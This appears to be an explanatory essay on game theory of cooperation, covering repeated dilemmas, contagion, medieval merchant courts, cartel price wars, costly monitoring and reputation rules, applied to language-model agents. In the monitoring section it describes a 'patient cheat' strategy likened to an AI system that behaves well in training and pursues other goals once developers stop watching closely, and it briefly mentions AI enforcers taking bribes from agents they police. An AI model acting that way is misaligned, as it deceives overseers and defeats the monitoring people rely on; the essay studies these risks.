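# Punishment and reputation among AI agents, and the monitoring they depend on

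## How future consequences can make cooperation pay

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, but all of them do better if all cooperate. Examples include two traders who could each ship shoddy goods and fishing crews that share a stock of fish. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked on such situations since about 1950. One of their main findings is that purely selfish parties can cooperate if a selfish act today leads to a loss for them later. That loss may be imposed by the victim, by strangers who hear of the act, or by someone willing to accept a loss of their own to punish it. Whoever imposes it must first find out what happened.

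The parties may be people, firms, or language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. Developers are building these agents to trade and negotiate with one another on behalf of owners whose interests differ, so the old question of what keeps selfish parties honest now applies to software too.

### Three games

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it dates to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In any social dilemma, to "defect" means to take the selfish action. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the payoffs below, with player A's first, to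 test language models.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets 1 more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. If the game is played only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

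The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Suppose three players each have one unit, which they can keep or put into a common pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally among all three, regardless of who contributed. Each contributed unit therefore returns half a unit to every player, including the contributor, so the group gains half a unit but the contributor loses half. Everyone ends with 1.5 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If one player free rides, contributing nothing but still taking a share of the pool, that player ends with 2 units and the two contributors end with 1 each.

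In the donation game, a donor can give a recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. Suppose *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, and two players decide simultaneously whether to donate to each other. Each gets 1 if both give and 0 if neither does. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 2. Adding one unit to every payoff gives the table above. Theorists more often let only one player give in each round, which suits the study of strangers who never get the chance to reciprocate.

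Players who care only about their own payoffs defect in each of these games when it is played once, and recent language models behave the same way. Tewolde and colleagues instructed six model set-ups to maximise their own points in four one-shot dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Five almost always defected. The sixth, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time, but in the public goods game it free-rode in roughly four out of five cases.

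### When the game goes on

In a repeated game, the same players meet over multiple rounds, and their later moves can depend on earlier ones. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so the game lasts five rounds on average when δ = 0.8. The formulas are the same if δ is instead a discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to the current one's, so δ can also measure patience.

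Now suppose that both players follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate in the first round, go on cooperating as long as nobody has defected, and after any defection defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects 3 once, and from the next round on both players defect and get 1 each. That comes to

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

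Cooperation pays at least as well when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or

δ ≥ 1/2.

A player who defects gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round. At δ = 1/2 the players can expect one later round on average, so the gain and loss cancel. At δ = 0.8 cooperating yields an expected 10 points and defecting yields 7, while at δ = 0.25 defecting yields more, 3.33 to 2.67. Waiting to defect later does not help, because the game ahead is the same in every round. The threat is also credible, because once a defection has triggered the punishment, a player who went back to cooperating alone would get 0 instead of 1.

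Under grim trigger, one mistake, or one move that a partner misreads, ends cooperation forever. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, is more forgiving and with these payoffs needs the same continuation probability of one half. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, caution that its success depended heavily on which other strategies had entered.

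Everything so far assumes that the players don't know which round is the last. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten. In round ten, there are no later rounds in which defection could be punished, so both defect. In round nine, they know that both will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so a threat to defect then has no force, and they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Cooperation still fails if the whole community can see every move perfectly. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for a donation game with a fixed number of rounds, where universal defection is the only equilibrium that holds up at every stage of play.

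In practice, though, people in long games of fixed length cooperate about as much as in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry. The backward argument holds only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain, and so on. A slight suspicion that the partner might be playing tit-for-tat can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile until near the end.

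Cooperation under grim trigger is one instance of a broader result, called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. If the players are patient enough, or the next round is likely enough, almost any achievable division of the gains can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as it gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. These equilibria include full cooperation, cooperation every other round, and many lopsided arrangements. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, however high δ is, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate.

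The folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium. Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that this does not establish whether a language model will recognise that equilibrium, select it or carry it out correctly. Experiments have to settle that, and their results can be hard to interpret in light of the theory. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the continuation probability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma between 0.7 and 0.9, the models' cooperation hardly changed. Cooperation is an equilibrium at all of these values because they lie above one half, so the result may not mean that the models are indifferent to the future. Testing values below one half would be more informative.

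### Three ways to make a defector pay

The simplest way to punish a defector is for the victim to stop cooperating with it. This is direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are both forms of it, and so is a buyer's decision to drop an unreliable supplier. The buyer only needs to recognise the supplier and remember how the last order went, and nobody else needs to know anything about it.

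Direct reciprocity works badly in groups because, as *When Punishment Pays* points out, a player cannot retaliate against one defector without hurting everyone else. In the three-player public goods game, if a contributor responds to a free rider by keeping the next unit, the free rider loses half a unit, but so does the third player, who did nothing wrong. If the third player then also stops contributing, the pool is empty. Direct reciprocity also fails where partners rarely meet twice, because the victim rarely gets a chance to retaliate.

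Strangers can also deter defection by refusing to help those who have refused others. Treating a partner according to how that partner treated others is called indirect reciprocity. It depends on reputation, which is what others believe about an agent from its past conduct. Zhu and colleagues isolate this mechanism in a donation game where players alternate between donor and recipient and no two players meet twice. If only the two parties to a donation see it, defection is the sole equilibrium, because a donor who refuses loses nothing. If everyone sees every decision, donors can agree to help only those who have never defected. A donor who gives then gives up 1 now and receives 2 in the next round, weighted by δ, while a donor who refuses receives nothing in any later round. Giving is therefore worthwhile when 2δ ≥ 1. The threshold for δ is again one half, or *c*/*b* in general, where *c*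 is the donor's loss and *b* is the recipient's gain.

A stranger who refuses to help a defector gives up nothing immediately and even keeps what they would have donated. But the stranger needs to know how the person now asking for help behaved towards third parties, and that record must be attached to the right name. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) gives an everyday example: before going into business with someone new, people call that person's former partners, but they seldom ask how those partners had behaved themselves. Without that information, a refusal meant as punishment looks the same as a selfish one, so a stranger who refuses to help a defector may get a bad reputation. Rules for judging reputations differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

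The third way is costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another's. In the earlier public goods game with one free rider, the free rider gets 2 and each contributor gets 1. If one contributor gives up 0.2 to impose a fine of 0.6, the free rider drops to 1.4, less than the 1.5 that contributing would have brought, and so has reason to contribute next time. Unlike withholding, this takes nothing from the other contributor. But the punisher now has 0.8 while the other contributor still has 1, and if the free rider reforms, both will benefit equally from the larger pool.

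A bystander who cooperates but leaves the burden of punishing defectors to others is a second-order free rider, and each contributor would prefer to be one. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how cooperators who do not punish do better than those who do and gradually displace them. Once punishers are scarce, the ordinary free riders return. Punishing therefore poses the same dilemma as contributing. Players can try to punish the bystanders too, but that requires a record of who punished as well as who contributed.

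Costly punishment also requires more detailed information about the original offence. A player who sees only the size of the pool can tell that somebody kept a unit and can stop contributing in response, but can't fine the player responsible without knowing who it was.

### Who sees what

Under public monitoring, all players see the same information about past actions, whether exact or noisy. For example, some of the reviews behind a seller's star rating on an online marketplace may be mistaken, but every buyer sees the same rating. Under private monitoring, each player sees only its own information, so players may disagree about what happened. Economists' usual example is the secret discount. When a shop secretly undercuts its rivals, they see only that their own sales have fallen, which could also happen in a slow month (Aoyagi, 2005).

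Punishment is usually a joint effort, so it matters whether players share the same information. Players who see the same score, even a wrong one, can start and stop punishing together. Players with separate impressions can't, because one of them may start punishing a defection that the others never noticed, and to the others this looks like a new defection. Theorists had extended the folk theorem to noisy public information by 1994, but a comparably general result for private information remained an open problem for many years afterwards, as *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) recounts.

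Communication can partly make up for players' limited view of each other's moves. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) studies players in a network who see only their neighbours' moves and can send messages only to those neighbours. He proves that a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, which means that removing any single player leaves the rest connected, so news never has to pass through one particular player. Zhu and colleagues study a community in which each recipient publicly announces what the donor did. They find that cooperation can survive at the same threshold as under full visibility if the announcements are true, but collapses if every recipient lies.

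Someone also has to report how others behaved. In experiments at the University of York in 2018, Nesterov found that people seldom passed on information about a partner when they had to give something up to do so, even when there was a public record to add it to. Groups could still build up habits of cooperation as reports accumulated. Reporting is therefore a small public good itself, and people can free-ride on others' reports just as they can on others' punishment.

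One remedy is an external monitor, a party or system outside the game that observes conduct and reports or acts on it. For example, a train's ticket inspector is paid to check passengers and confront fare dodgers, so honest passengers don't have to. But they then depend on the inspector being present, competent and honest.

Monitoring records can differ in what they contain as well as in who keeps them. A value-neutral record states who did what to whom, without passing a verdict or favouring any party's aims. For example, a library's loan register lists the borrower's name and the dates the book went out and came back, and the reader decides whether returning it three weeks late was negligence or bad luck. A star rating, by contrast, includes the reviewer's judgement. The simplest record that Clark and colleagues consider, a running count of a player's defections, falls between the two.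 It contains no opinion, but it omits whom the player defected against, so it cannot distinguish a cheat from someone who refused to deal with cheats.

The same four questions apply to a merchants' court, a rating site or a population of language models. Does the record contain bare actions, their circumstances, or someone's verdict on them? Who keeps it, and does the keeper gain by distorting it? Who punishes, and what do they lose by doing so? What makes the arrangement fail? It can fail because of noise, lies or too many defectors to shun. Less obviously, it can also fail when players can delete entries or return under new names, because they then have no need to fear the record.

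## Merchant courts and cartels: cooperation among parties who cannot watch each other

A community can sometimes deter cheating without keeping any record of it. Suppose that players are paired at random in every round to play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 3. Players see only their own matches and can't recognise one another, so a victim can't find the cheat again and strangers don't know whom to shun. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that cooperation can survive even here, because a victim can retaliate against everybody.

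### Defection that spreads

In Kandori's contagion equilibrium, each player cooperates until one of their own matches ends in anything other than mutual cooperation, then permanently defects on everyone they meet. This is grim trigger applied to a whole community. The cheat's victim starts to defect, then so does the victim's next partner, and eventually the cheat meets partners who defect.

For example, this deters cheating in a group of four when the continuation probability is 0.8. The cheat collects 3 in the first round. In the second round there are two defectors, the cheat and the victim, who meet each other with probability one-third. Otherwise each meets one of the two remaining cooperators, the cheat collects another 3, and from then on all four defect. A player who cheats and keeps defecting expects on average about 8.45 points in total, compared with 10 for one who cooperates.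 To deter cheating, the continuation probability must be at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for two players who meet every time, because the punishment takes longer to arrive.

In bigger groups it takes longer still. With a continuation probability of 0.8, cheating earns about 9.87 points in a group of ten and 10.12 in a group of twelve, so it is worthwhile in the group of twelve. For any finite group, though, a high enough continuation probability deters cheating.

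The victims also need a reason to pass the defection on, and Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* why they may not have one. Someone who has just met the first defector knows that nearly everyone else is still cooperating, and may prefer to accept the loss and keep cooperating to delay the collapse. Kandori avoided this problem by assuming that a player who cooperates with a defector loses a lot, but the loss he needs becomes implausibly large as the group grows.

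A more forgiving rule works better. In Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), all players see the same random number after each round, and everyone returns to cooperating whenever it exceeds a cutoff. These amnesties shorten the punishment, so a victim gains less by trying to slow the spread of defection. Suppose the cutoff makes players just indifferent between cheating and cooperating when everyone else cooperates. Victims will then want to defect, because one more defector makes less difference once defection has started to spread. In the group of four, the chance of an amnesty can be as high as 14% per round before players gain by cheating. Ellison also showed that sufficiently patient players can cooperate without the shared random number.

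Amnesties also limit the damage from mistakes. Under Kandori's rule, a single accidental defection in the group of four has a two-thirds chance of turning everyone into a permanent defector by the end of the next round. With amnesties, patient players who make rare, independent mistakes still cooperate nearly all the time. Without the shared random number, cooperation eventually breaks down, though sufficiently patient players may lose little if mistakes are rare enough.

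A player who always defects is a worse problem, because that player restarts the contagion after each amnesty. Ellison thought it implausible that everyone in a large population would be rational and know the others' strategies. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that the problem extends beyond contagion. They suppose that each player has some fixed chance, even a small one, of being someone who always defects, and that players can't identify their partners. As the group grows, rational players defect almost all the time in every equilibrium, however patient they are.

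In their argument, a rational player imitates a stubborn defector. A group with ten stubborn defectors and one imitator behaves exactly like a group with eleven stubborn defectors. When a large group contains an uncertain number of defectors, ten and eleven are about equally likely, so one player's imitation hardly changes the others' expected behavior. The imitator therefore keeps the gains from defecting and suffers almost no extra punishment.

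People don't seem to rely on contagion in practice either. Heller and Mohlin (2017) note in *Observations on Cooperation* that behaviour in laboratory experiments doesn't match it, and suggest this is because contagion is fragile when a few committed players are present. Kandori's second result points to a sturdier arrangement, in which every player carries a label that strangers can read and that changes with the player's conduct. A patient community can then sustain any mutually beneficial outcome, but someone has to issue the labels and keep them accurate.

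### A judge who keeps the record

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) gave this job to a judge. They were writing about the law merchant, the commercial code that medieval European traders developed for themselves, and the fairs of Champagne, which dominated international trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant could sell shoddy cloth at a fair and leave before the buyer noticed. The judges could award damages but had little power over a merchant who lived far away, so it isn't obvious why he would have paid.

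In the model, each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs are the ones used so far minus 1, so that not trading counts as zero. An honest trade then brings 1 to each side, while a cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. The traders form two endless lines that move past each other, so no two ever meet twice and no trader's conduct can affect their own future partners. Contagion therefore can't punish a cheat. If traders know nothing about their partners' pasts, all of them cheat in every equilibrium. If they know everything, honesty is an equilibrium at or above the same threshold of one half as before, but keeping every trader informed about every other would be far too expensive.

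The judge supplies much less information. Before trading, each party can pay a query fee to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If one party then cheats, a victim who paid for a query can complain, at a further cost, and the judge investigates and awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge permanently records any unpaid judgment, and other traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has one. The table assumes a continuation probability of 0.8, a query fee of 0.25, and no loss when one trader pays another.

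| Rule | What it gives traders a reason to do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Only traders who queried can complain | Check their partners | A fee below 1, the gain from an honest trade |
| The victim receives the damages | Report cheating | Damages at least equal to the cost of complaining |
| The cheat owes damages | Trade honestly | Damages of at least 1, the extra gain from cheating |
| An unpaid judgment ends honest trade | Pay the damages | Damages of at most 3 |
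| Traders expect cheating from anyone with an unpaid judgment | Boycott the defaulter | Nothing further, since cheating or refusing is already the best reply |

Damages can be no higher than 3, which is the value of staying in business: an honest trade brings 0.75 after the query fee, and the trader can expect four more rounds. If damages were higher, a cheat would rather quit trading than pay. Victims would foresee this and stop complaining, and then nothing would deter cheating. Damages must therefore be high enough to deter cheating while staying low enough that a cheat will pay them. They are harder to collect if traders' wealth is tied up in land or family connections, because turning it into a payment destroys part of its value.

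The query rule solves a free-rider problem. A trader who checks a partner's record helps deter cheating against everybody, but would rather save the fee and let others check. The rule gives each trader a private reason to check, because only those who made the query can complain if they are cheated. Traders who skip it have no protection, so their partners cheat them.

When everyone follows the rules, nobody complains or pays damages, so the only running cost is the query fee, which leaves each trader with 0.75 per round instead of 1. The system can also withstand strong temptation to cheat. In one case that Milgrom and colleagues calculate, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, a complaint costs three times the profit from an honest trade, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. Honesty is still an equilibrium if the continuation probability is at least 0.9.

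The judge's record lists only unpaid verdicts, so a trader who cheated last year and paid has the same record as one who never cheated. This keeps the record short and easy to consult, but it is useful only if the judge's verdicts are correct. It also matters that traders can't edit it. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, shows that when players can add or remove signals from their own records, those who expect to stay in the community long enough will almost never cooperate.

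The basic model assumes an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues then allow the judge to demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to report an unpaid judgment against them. The trader cannot warn anyone else. The threat still fails in one equilibrium, because traders expect a judge who has received one bribe to demand another every time. Paying would destroy the value of future trade, so a trader who paid would do best to cheat once and leave, earning 1.75 minus the bribe with the numbers above. A trader who refuses misses one round but keeps future trade worth 3. Traders therefore refuse, and the judge gets no bribe and loses a fee.

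Milgrom and colleagues leave a harder kind of corruption unsolved, in which a cheat bribes the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. The cheat could take 1.75 from each new victim and share it with the judge, so both would gain. The victims have paid for a query and been misled, but they can't tell the next trader. AI enforcers that accept payments from the agents they police raise the same problem.

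Historians have challenged the model's account of the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie re-examined them in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012) and found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that merchants at the fairs didn't have to make queries. Officials controlled who came in and out, and could imprison a merchant caught cheating. The model shows that a judge without police powers could support honest trade, but Champagne is poor evidence that one did. Milgrom and colleagues also explain why states might have taken over enforcement. A court that can seize property can save traders the query fee, because they don't all need to check every partner.

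### False alarms and price wars

The judge in this model always finds out who cheated, but most monitors sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss real offences. Suppose two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can't see each other's moves and respond only to a public alarm. The alarm sounds with probability 0.05 after a round in which both cooperated, and with probability *q* after a round in which one defected. After the first alarm, both players defect in every round and get 1 each.

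With a continuation probability of 0.8, permanent defection is worth 5 points. The value of cooperating, *V*, is therefore

*V* = 2 + 0.8(0.95*V* + 0.05 × 5),

which gives *V* ≈ 9.17. It would be 10 without false alarms. A player who defects once and then cooperates for as long as no alarm sounds can expect

3 + 0.8[(1 − *q*)*V* + 5*q*].

This is no more than *V* if *q* is at least 0.35. An alarm replaces a future worth 9.17 with one worth 5. The next round comes only with probability 0.8, so the expected loss is about 3.33 points when the players choose their moves. Defecting gains 1 point, so deterring it requires that defecting raise the chance of an alarm by at least 0.30.

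False alarms make defection harder to deter than this suggests. If *f* is the chance of a false alarm, the same calculation gives *q* ≥ 0.25 + 2*f*, so each additional percentage point of false alarms requires two more percentage points of detection. One maintains the gap between the two probabilities. The other is needed because false alarms make cooperation less valuable, which makes the threat of losing it a weaker deterrent. If more than 37.5% of cooperative rounds set off the alarm, even perfect detection can't deter defection.

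In this equilibrium nobody defects before an alarm, so every first alarm is false, and both players know it. They still have to respond, because if they ignored alarms, defecting would carry no penalty and cooperation would break down. Each player also expects the other to defect once an alarm has sounded, so defecting is the best reply.

A good alarm allows a shorter punishment. If *q* is 0.9, two rounds of mutual defection after each alarm are enough to deter cheating, although one isn't. The players then return to cooperation, which is worth about 9.66 instead of 9.17.

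Cartels work in a similar way. Members agree to sell less so that the price stays high, at their customers' expense, but each could gain by secretly selling more. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which each firm knows its own output and the market price but can't see its rivals' output or the strength of demand. A low price may mean that a firm oversold or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods, which lowers everyone's profits, and then resume the cartel.

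A firm that oversells earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The cartel holds together if the expected loss from a war cancels the gain from selling a little more. As with the alarm, no firm cheats in this equilibrium. Weak demand sets off every war, and the firms know this, but they fight anyway because each would otherwise gain by overselling. A war hurts every firm because they sell the same product in the same market and cannot punish one rival alone. To make wars rarer and shorter, they may sell somewhat more than a monopolist would, giving up some profit in normal times.

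Green and Porter used this to argue that repeated price wars may be part of how a stable cartel works. Observers had often taken price wars as a sign that a cartel was falling apart, and had sometimes concluded that regulators needn't intervene. Price wars among pricing algorithms likewise don't rule out collusion.

Their main historical case was the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel whose freight included grain carried from Chicago to New York. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether shifts in demand and costs alone could explain the movements in prices and quantities. Porter rejected that hypothesis in favour of one in which the railways switched between collusion and competition. His estimates roughly matched Green and Porter's example, in which each normal week has a 2.5% chance of triggering a ten-week price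 war, or about one war a year.

However, a price war set off by a secret discount could look the same in the price data as one set off by a bad week for grain. Ellison (1994), the economist who added amnesties to contagion, reexamined the railway data for the causes of the wars and for signs of secret price cuts, and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee*, added data on the commodity markets and found that unexpected booms in the New York corn market were among the triggers. This is stronger evidence that events outside the cartel could set off a war, though it doesn't prove that no railway ever cheated.

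American bromine producers colluded, with interruptions, between 1885 and 1914. *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion* (Levenstein 1997) attributes some of their price wars to imperfect monitoring, but finds that firms used the more severe ones as a bargaining tactic to try to force a new agreement. So a price war can be a response to a bad signal, a punishment for real cheating, or a way of demanding a larger share.

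### The cost of watching

Good monitoring can be expensive even if it never finds anything. In the law merchant model, traders pay the query fee before every trade, although nobody they ask about has ever cheated. Two partners who have dealt honestly for years might reasonably check less often. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduction in monitoring. An observer can measure trust by how often an agent checks, without knowing what the agent believes or feels.

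The model is a repeated game between two players in which checking what the partner did lowers a player's payoff. A buyer, for example, may need time to work out whether a delivered product is genuine. A tit-for-tat player has to check in every round, while players who always cooperate or always defect never do.

A player using the trusting strategy starts with tit-for-tat, checking the partner's move every round. After seeing enough cooperation, the player keeps cooperating but checks only occasionally. In the main version, this change comes after three cooperative moves, and the player then checks each round with probability one-quarter. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 point per round, and each check deducts 0.25 points. Over fifty rounds, a tit-for-tat player loses 12.5 points to monitoring, while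 a trusting player whose partner always cooperates loses about 3.7.

It also creates an opportunity for a more patient kind of cheat. Perret and colleagues include a strategy that cooperates until the partner trusts it and then always defects. They compare it to an AI system that behaves well during training and pursues other goals once developers stop watching closely. Against a partner who checks one round in four, this cheat defects about four times on average, including the time it is caught.

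The researchers calculated how a population of 100 players would change if players tended to copy those who earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat became less common as monitoring became more expensive. The trusting strategy was the most common at intermediate costs, and always defecting was the most common at high costs. But at every cost studied, cooperation was more frequent when the trusting strategy and the strategy that exploits it were both available than when neither was.

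The benefit was largest in games where defecting against a cooperator brought a large gain. It was small in the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but cooperating alone is risky. In that game, tit-for-tat mainly helps cooperation get started. Players who always cooperate then do well without monitoring anyone.

Mistakes made trust more useful. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations. A trusting player who isn't looking doesn't notice the mistake, so cooperation continues. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting strategies raised cooperation most when players made mistakes in about 2% to 3% of their moves, and they still helped at error rates of up to 10%. When players made mistakes in the stag hunt, trusting strategies increased cooperation there too.

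When the probability of a check fell further, from 25% to 4%, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma but rose in the stag hunt and in the snowdrift game, in which a player does better to cooperate if the other defects. At 4%, the patient cheat can expect about 21 profitable defections in a fifty-round game instead of four, so the reduced burden of monitoring comes with a much larger risk. The model doesn't show where players would settle if they could adjust how often they check, because Perret and colleagues fixed both that probability and the amount of cooperation needed to establish trust. Players in the model also can't regain trust after losing it. Allowing that might rescue more partnerships after a mistake, but it could also give the patient cheat a second chance.

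## Models of reputation: what a record has to contain

Indirect reciprocity depends on a record of how strangers treated other people, but a list of their past acts may not be enough to judge them fairly. Theorists usually study this problem with the one-sided donation game, in which a randomly chosen donor can give a randomly chosen recipient a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to the donor.

### Counting good deeds

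Nowak and Sigmund (1998) proposed a simple record in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Every player has an image score, which rises by one point when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Donors help recipients whose scores are high enough. A player who refuses saves *c* but loses *b* later if the next donor knows about the refusal. If donors know a recipient's score with probability *q*, a player who refuses loses *qb* on average, so helping is worthwhile when *q* > *c*/*b*. When *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, for example, donors need to know the score more than one time in five.

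People respond to such records. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment that Wedekind and Milinski ran with eight groups of ten Swiss students. A student could give up 2 francs so that another received 4. The students played under pseudonyms, knew the recipient could never repay them directly, and could see what the recipient had done as a donor. They gave more often to students who had been generous to others.

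If every refusal to help lowers a player's score by a point, a player who refuses to help a known defector loses a point just like one who refuses out of greed. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, explain how this removes the incentive to discriminate. Suppose a donor gives up 1 unit of payoff by helping, and the resulting improvement in the donor's score is worth 3 units of future help. The donor then does best to help everyone, including known defectors. If the improvement is worth only half a unit, the donor does best to help nobody. The recipient's score makes no difference in either case, because it doesn't affect what the donor will receive later. Only a donor who is indifferent between helping and refusing is willing to help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

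Later theorists also found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when donors sometimes fail to give the help they intended, according to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*.

### Taking the recipient into account

The economist Robert Sugden had described a remedy in 1986, counting a refusal against the donor only if the recipient deserved help. In the version known as simple standing, reputations are either good or bad. Donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and each act gives the donor a new reputation.

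| | Recipient is good | Recipient is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor helps** | Donor becomes good | Donor becomes good |
| **Donor refuses** | Donor becomes bad | Donor becomes good |

A two-valued version of image scoring differs only in the bottom right cell, where the donor becomes bad. To see the effect, suppose Ada, Ben, Cal and Dee all start with good reputations and Dee selfishly refuses to help Ada. After that, all four help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

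| Encounter | Under image scoring | Under simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| Dee refuses Ada | Dee becomes bad | Dee becomes bad |
| Ada meets Dee | Ada refuses and becomes bad | Ada refuses and stays good |
| Ben meets Ada | Ben refuses and becomes bad | Ben helps and stays good |
| Cal meets Ben | Cal refuses and becomes bad | Cal helps and stays good |
| Dee meets Cal | Dee refuses and stays bad | Dee helps and becomes good |

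Under image scoring, one selfish act ruins all four reputations, and nobody can recover because everyone now refuses everyone else. Under simple standing, Ada can punish Dee without losing her reputation, and Dee regains a good one by helping once. Nowak and Sigmund's running totals would slow the collapse, since a player with many good deeds could refuse a few times and keep a good reputation, but each refusal would still lower the player's total by a point.

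Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004, 2006) searched for other rules that work, letting the verdict on a donor depend on the act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. With two possibilities for each, there are eight situations to judge and 2⁸ = 256 ways to judge them. Combining these with the 16 possible ways of deciding whom to help gives 4,096 strategies. Eight of them, the "leading eight", can keep a population cooperative and resist defectors.

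*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) numbers the leading eight rules L1 to L8. The rules agree on five of the eight situations. A donor who helps a good recipient becomes good and a donor who refuses one becomes bad, whatever the donor's previous reputation. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The rules differ on the other three situations, in which the recipient is bad and either a good donor helps, a bad donor helps, or a bad donor refuses. Each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of verdicts on these three situations gives one of the eight rules.

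L3 is simple standing, and L6 is stern judging, under which helping a bad recipient makes the donor bad. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that this rule emerged in simulations of how social norms evolve, and attributed its success to its simplicity. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) has since characterised all the stable rules, including the leading eight, for the case where everyone shares the same verdicts, even if players sometimes make mistakes.

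It is a strong assumption that all agents share the same verdicts about each other's reputations. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's framework, a central authority notes everyone's behaviour and assigns the reputations.

### When observers judge for themselves

Hilbe and colleagues removed this authority. In their main simulations, each of fifty players keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. The donor and recipient always learn what the donor did, and every other player learns it with probability 0.9. Anyone who learns of the act has a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or refusal for help. The players then update their own opinions of the donor.

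On average about 45 players learn of each act, so more than two of them get it wrong. One wrong opinion can lead to others. Suppose only Ben thinks Ada is bad, and he refuses to help her. Ben considers this justified, but everyone else sees him refuse a good recipient and concludes that he is bad. Pires and Santos (2025) call this problem the "punishment dilemma" in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*.

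Some rules limit the spread of disagreement between observers better than others. Under simple standing, all observers who correctly see a donor help someone judge the donor good, even if they disagree about the recipient. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about the recipient reach opposite verdicts on the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses.

Hilbe and colleagues calculated what happens after one player wrongly thinks another is bad, if nobody makes further errors. Under simple standing, everyone is certain to regain a good reputation, in a time roughly proportional to population size. Under stern judging, a population of fifty has a 2% chance of never recovering. In that case, the player who made the mistake ends up thinking that everyone else is bad, and they all think the same of that player. When the population does recover, it takes 175 encounters on average. With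 more than two new errors per encounter, more errors occur long before such a slow recovery could finish.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of ninety to see whether observers could still recognise defectors. A third of the players used one of the leading eight, a third always helped and a third never did. They also ran evolutionary simulations in which players tended to copy those with higher payoffs and occasionally tried a random strategy. Each rule competed separately against always helping and never helping, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. For each rule, the table gives the three verdicts on which the rules differ, how often its users thought a player who never helped was good, and how much of the time it prevailed in the evolutionary simulations.

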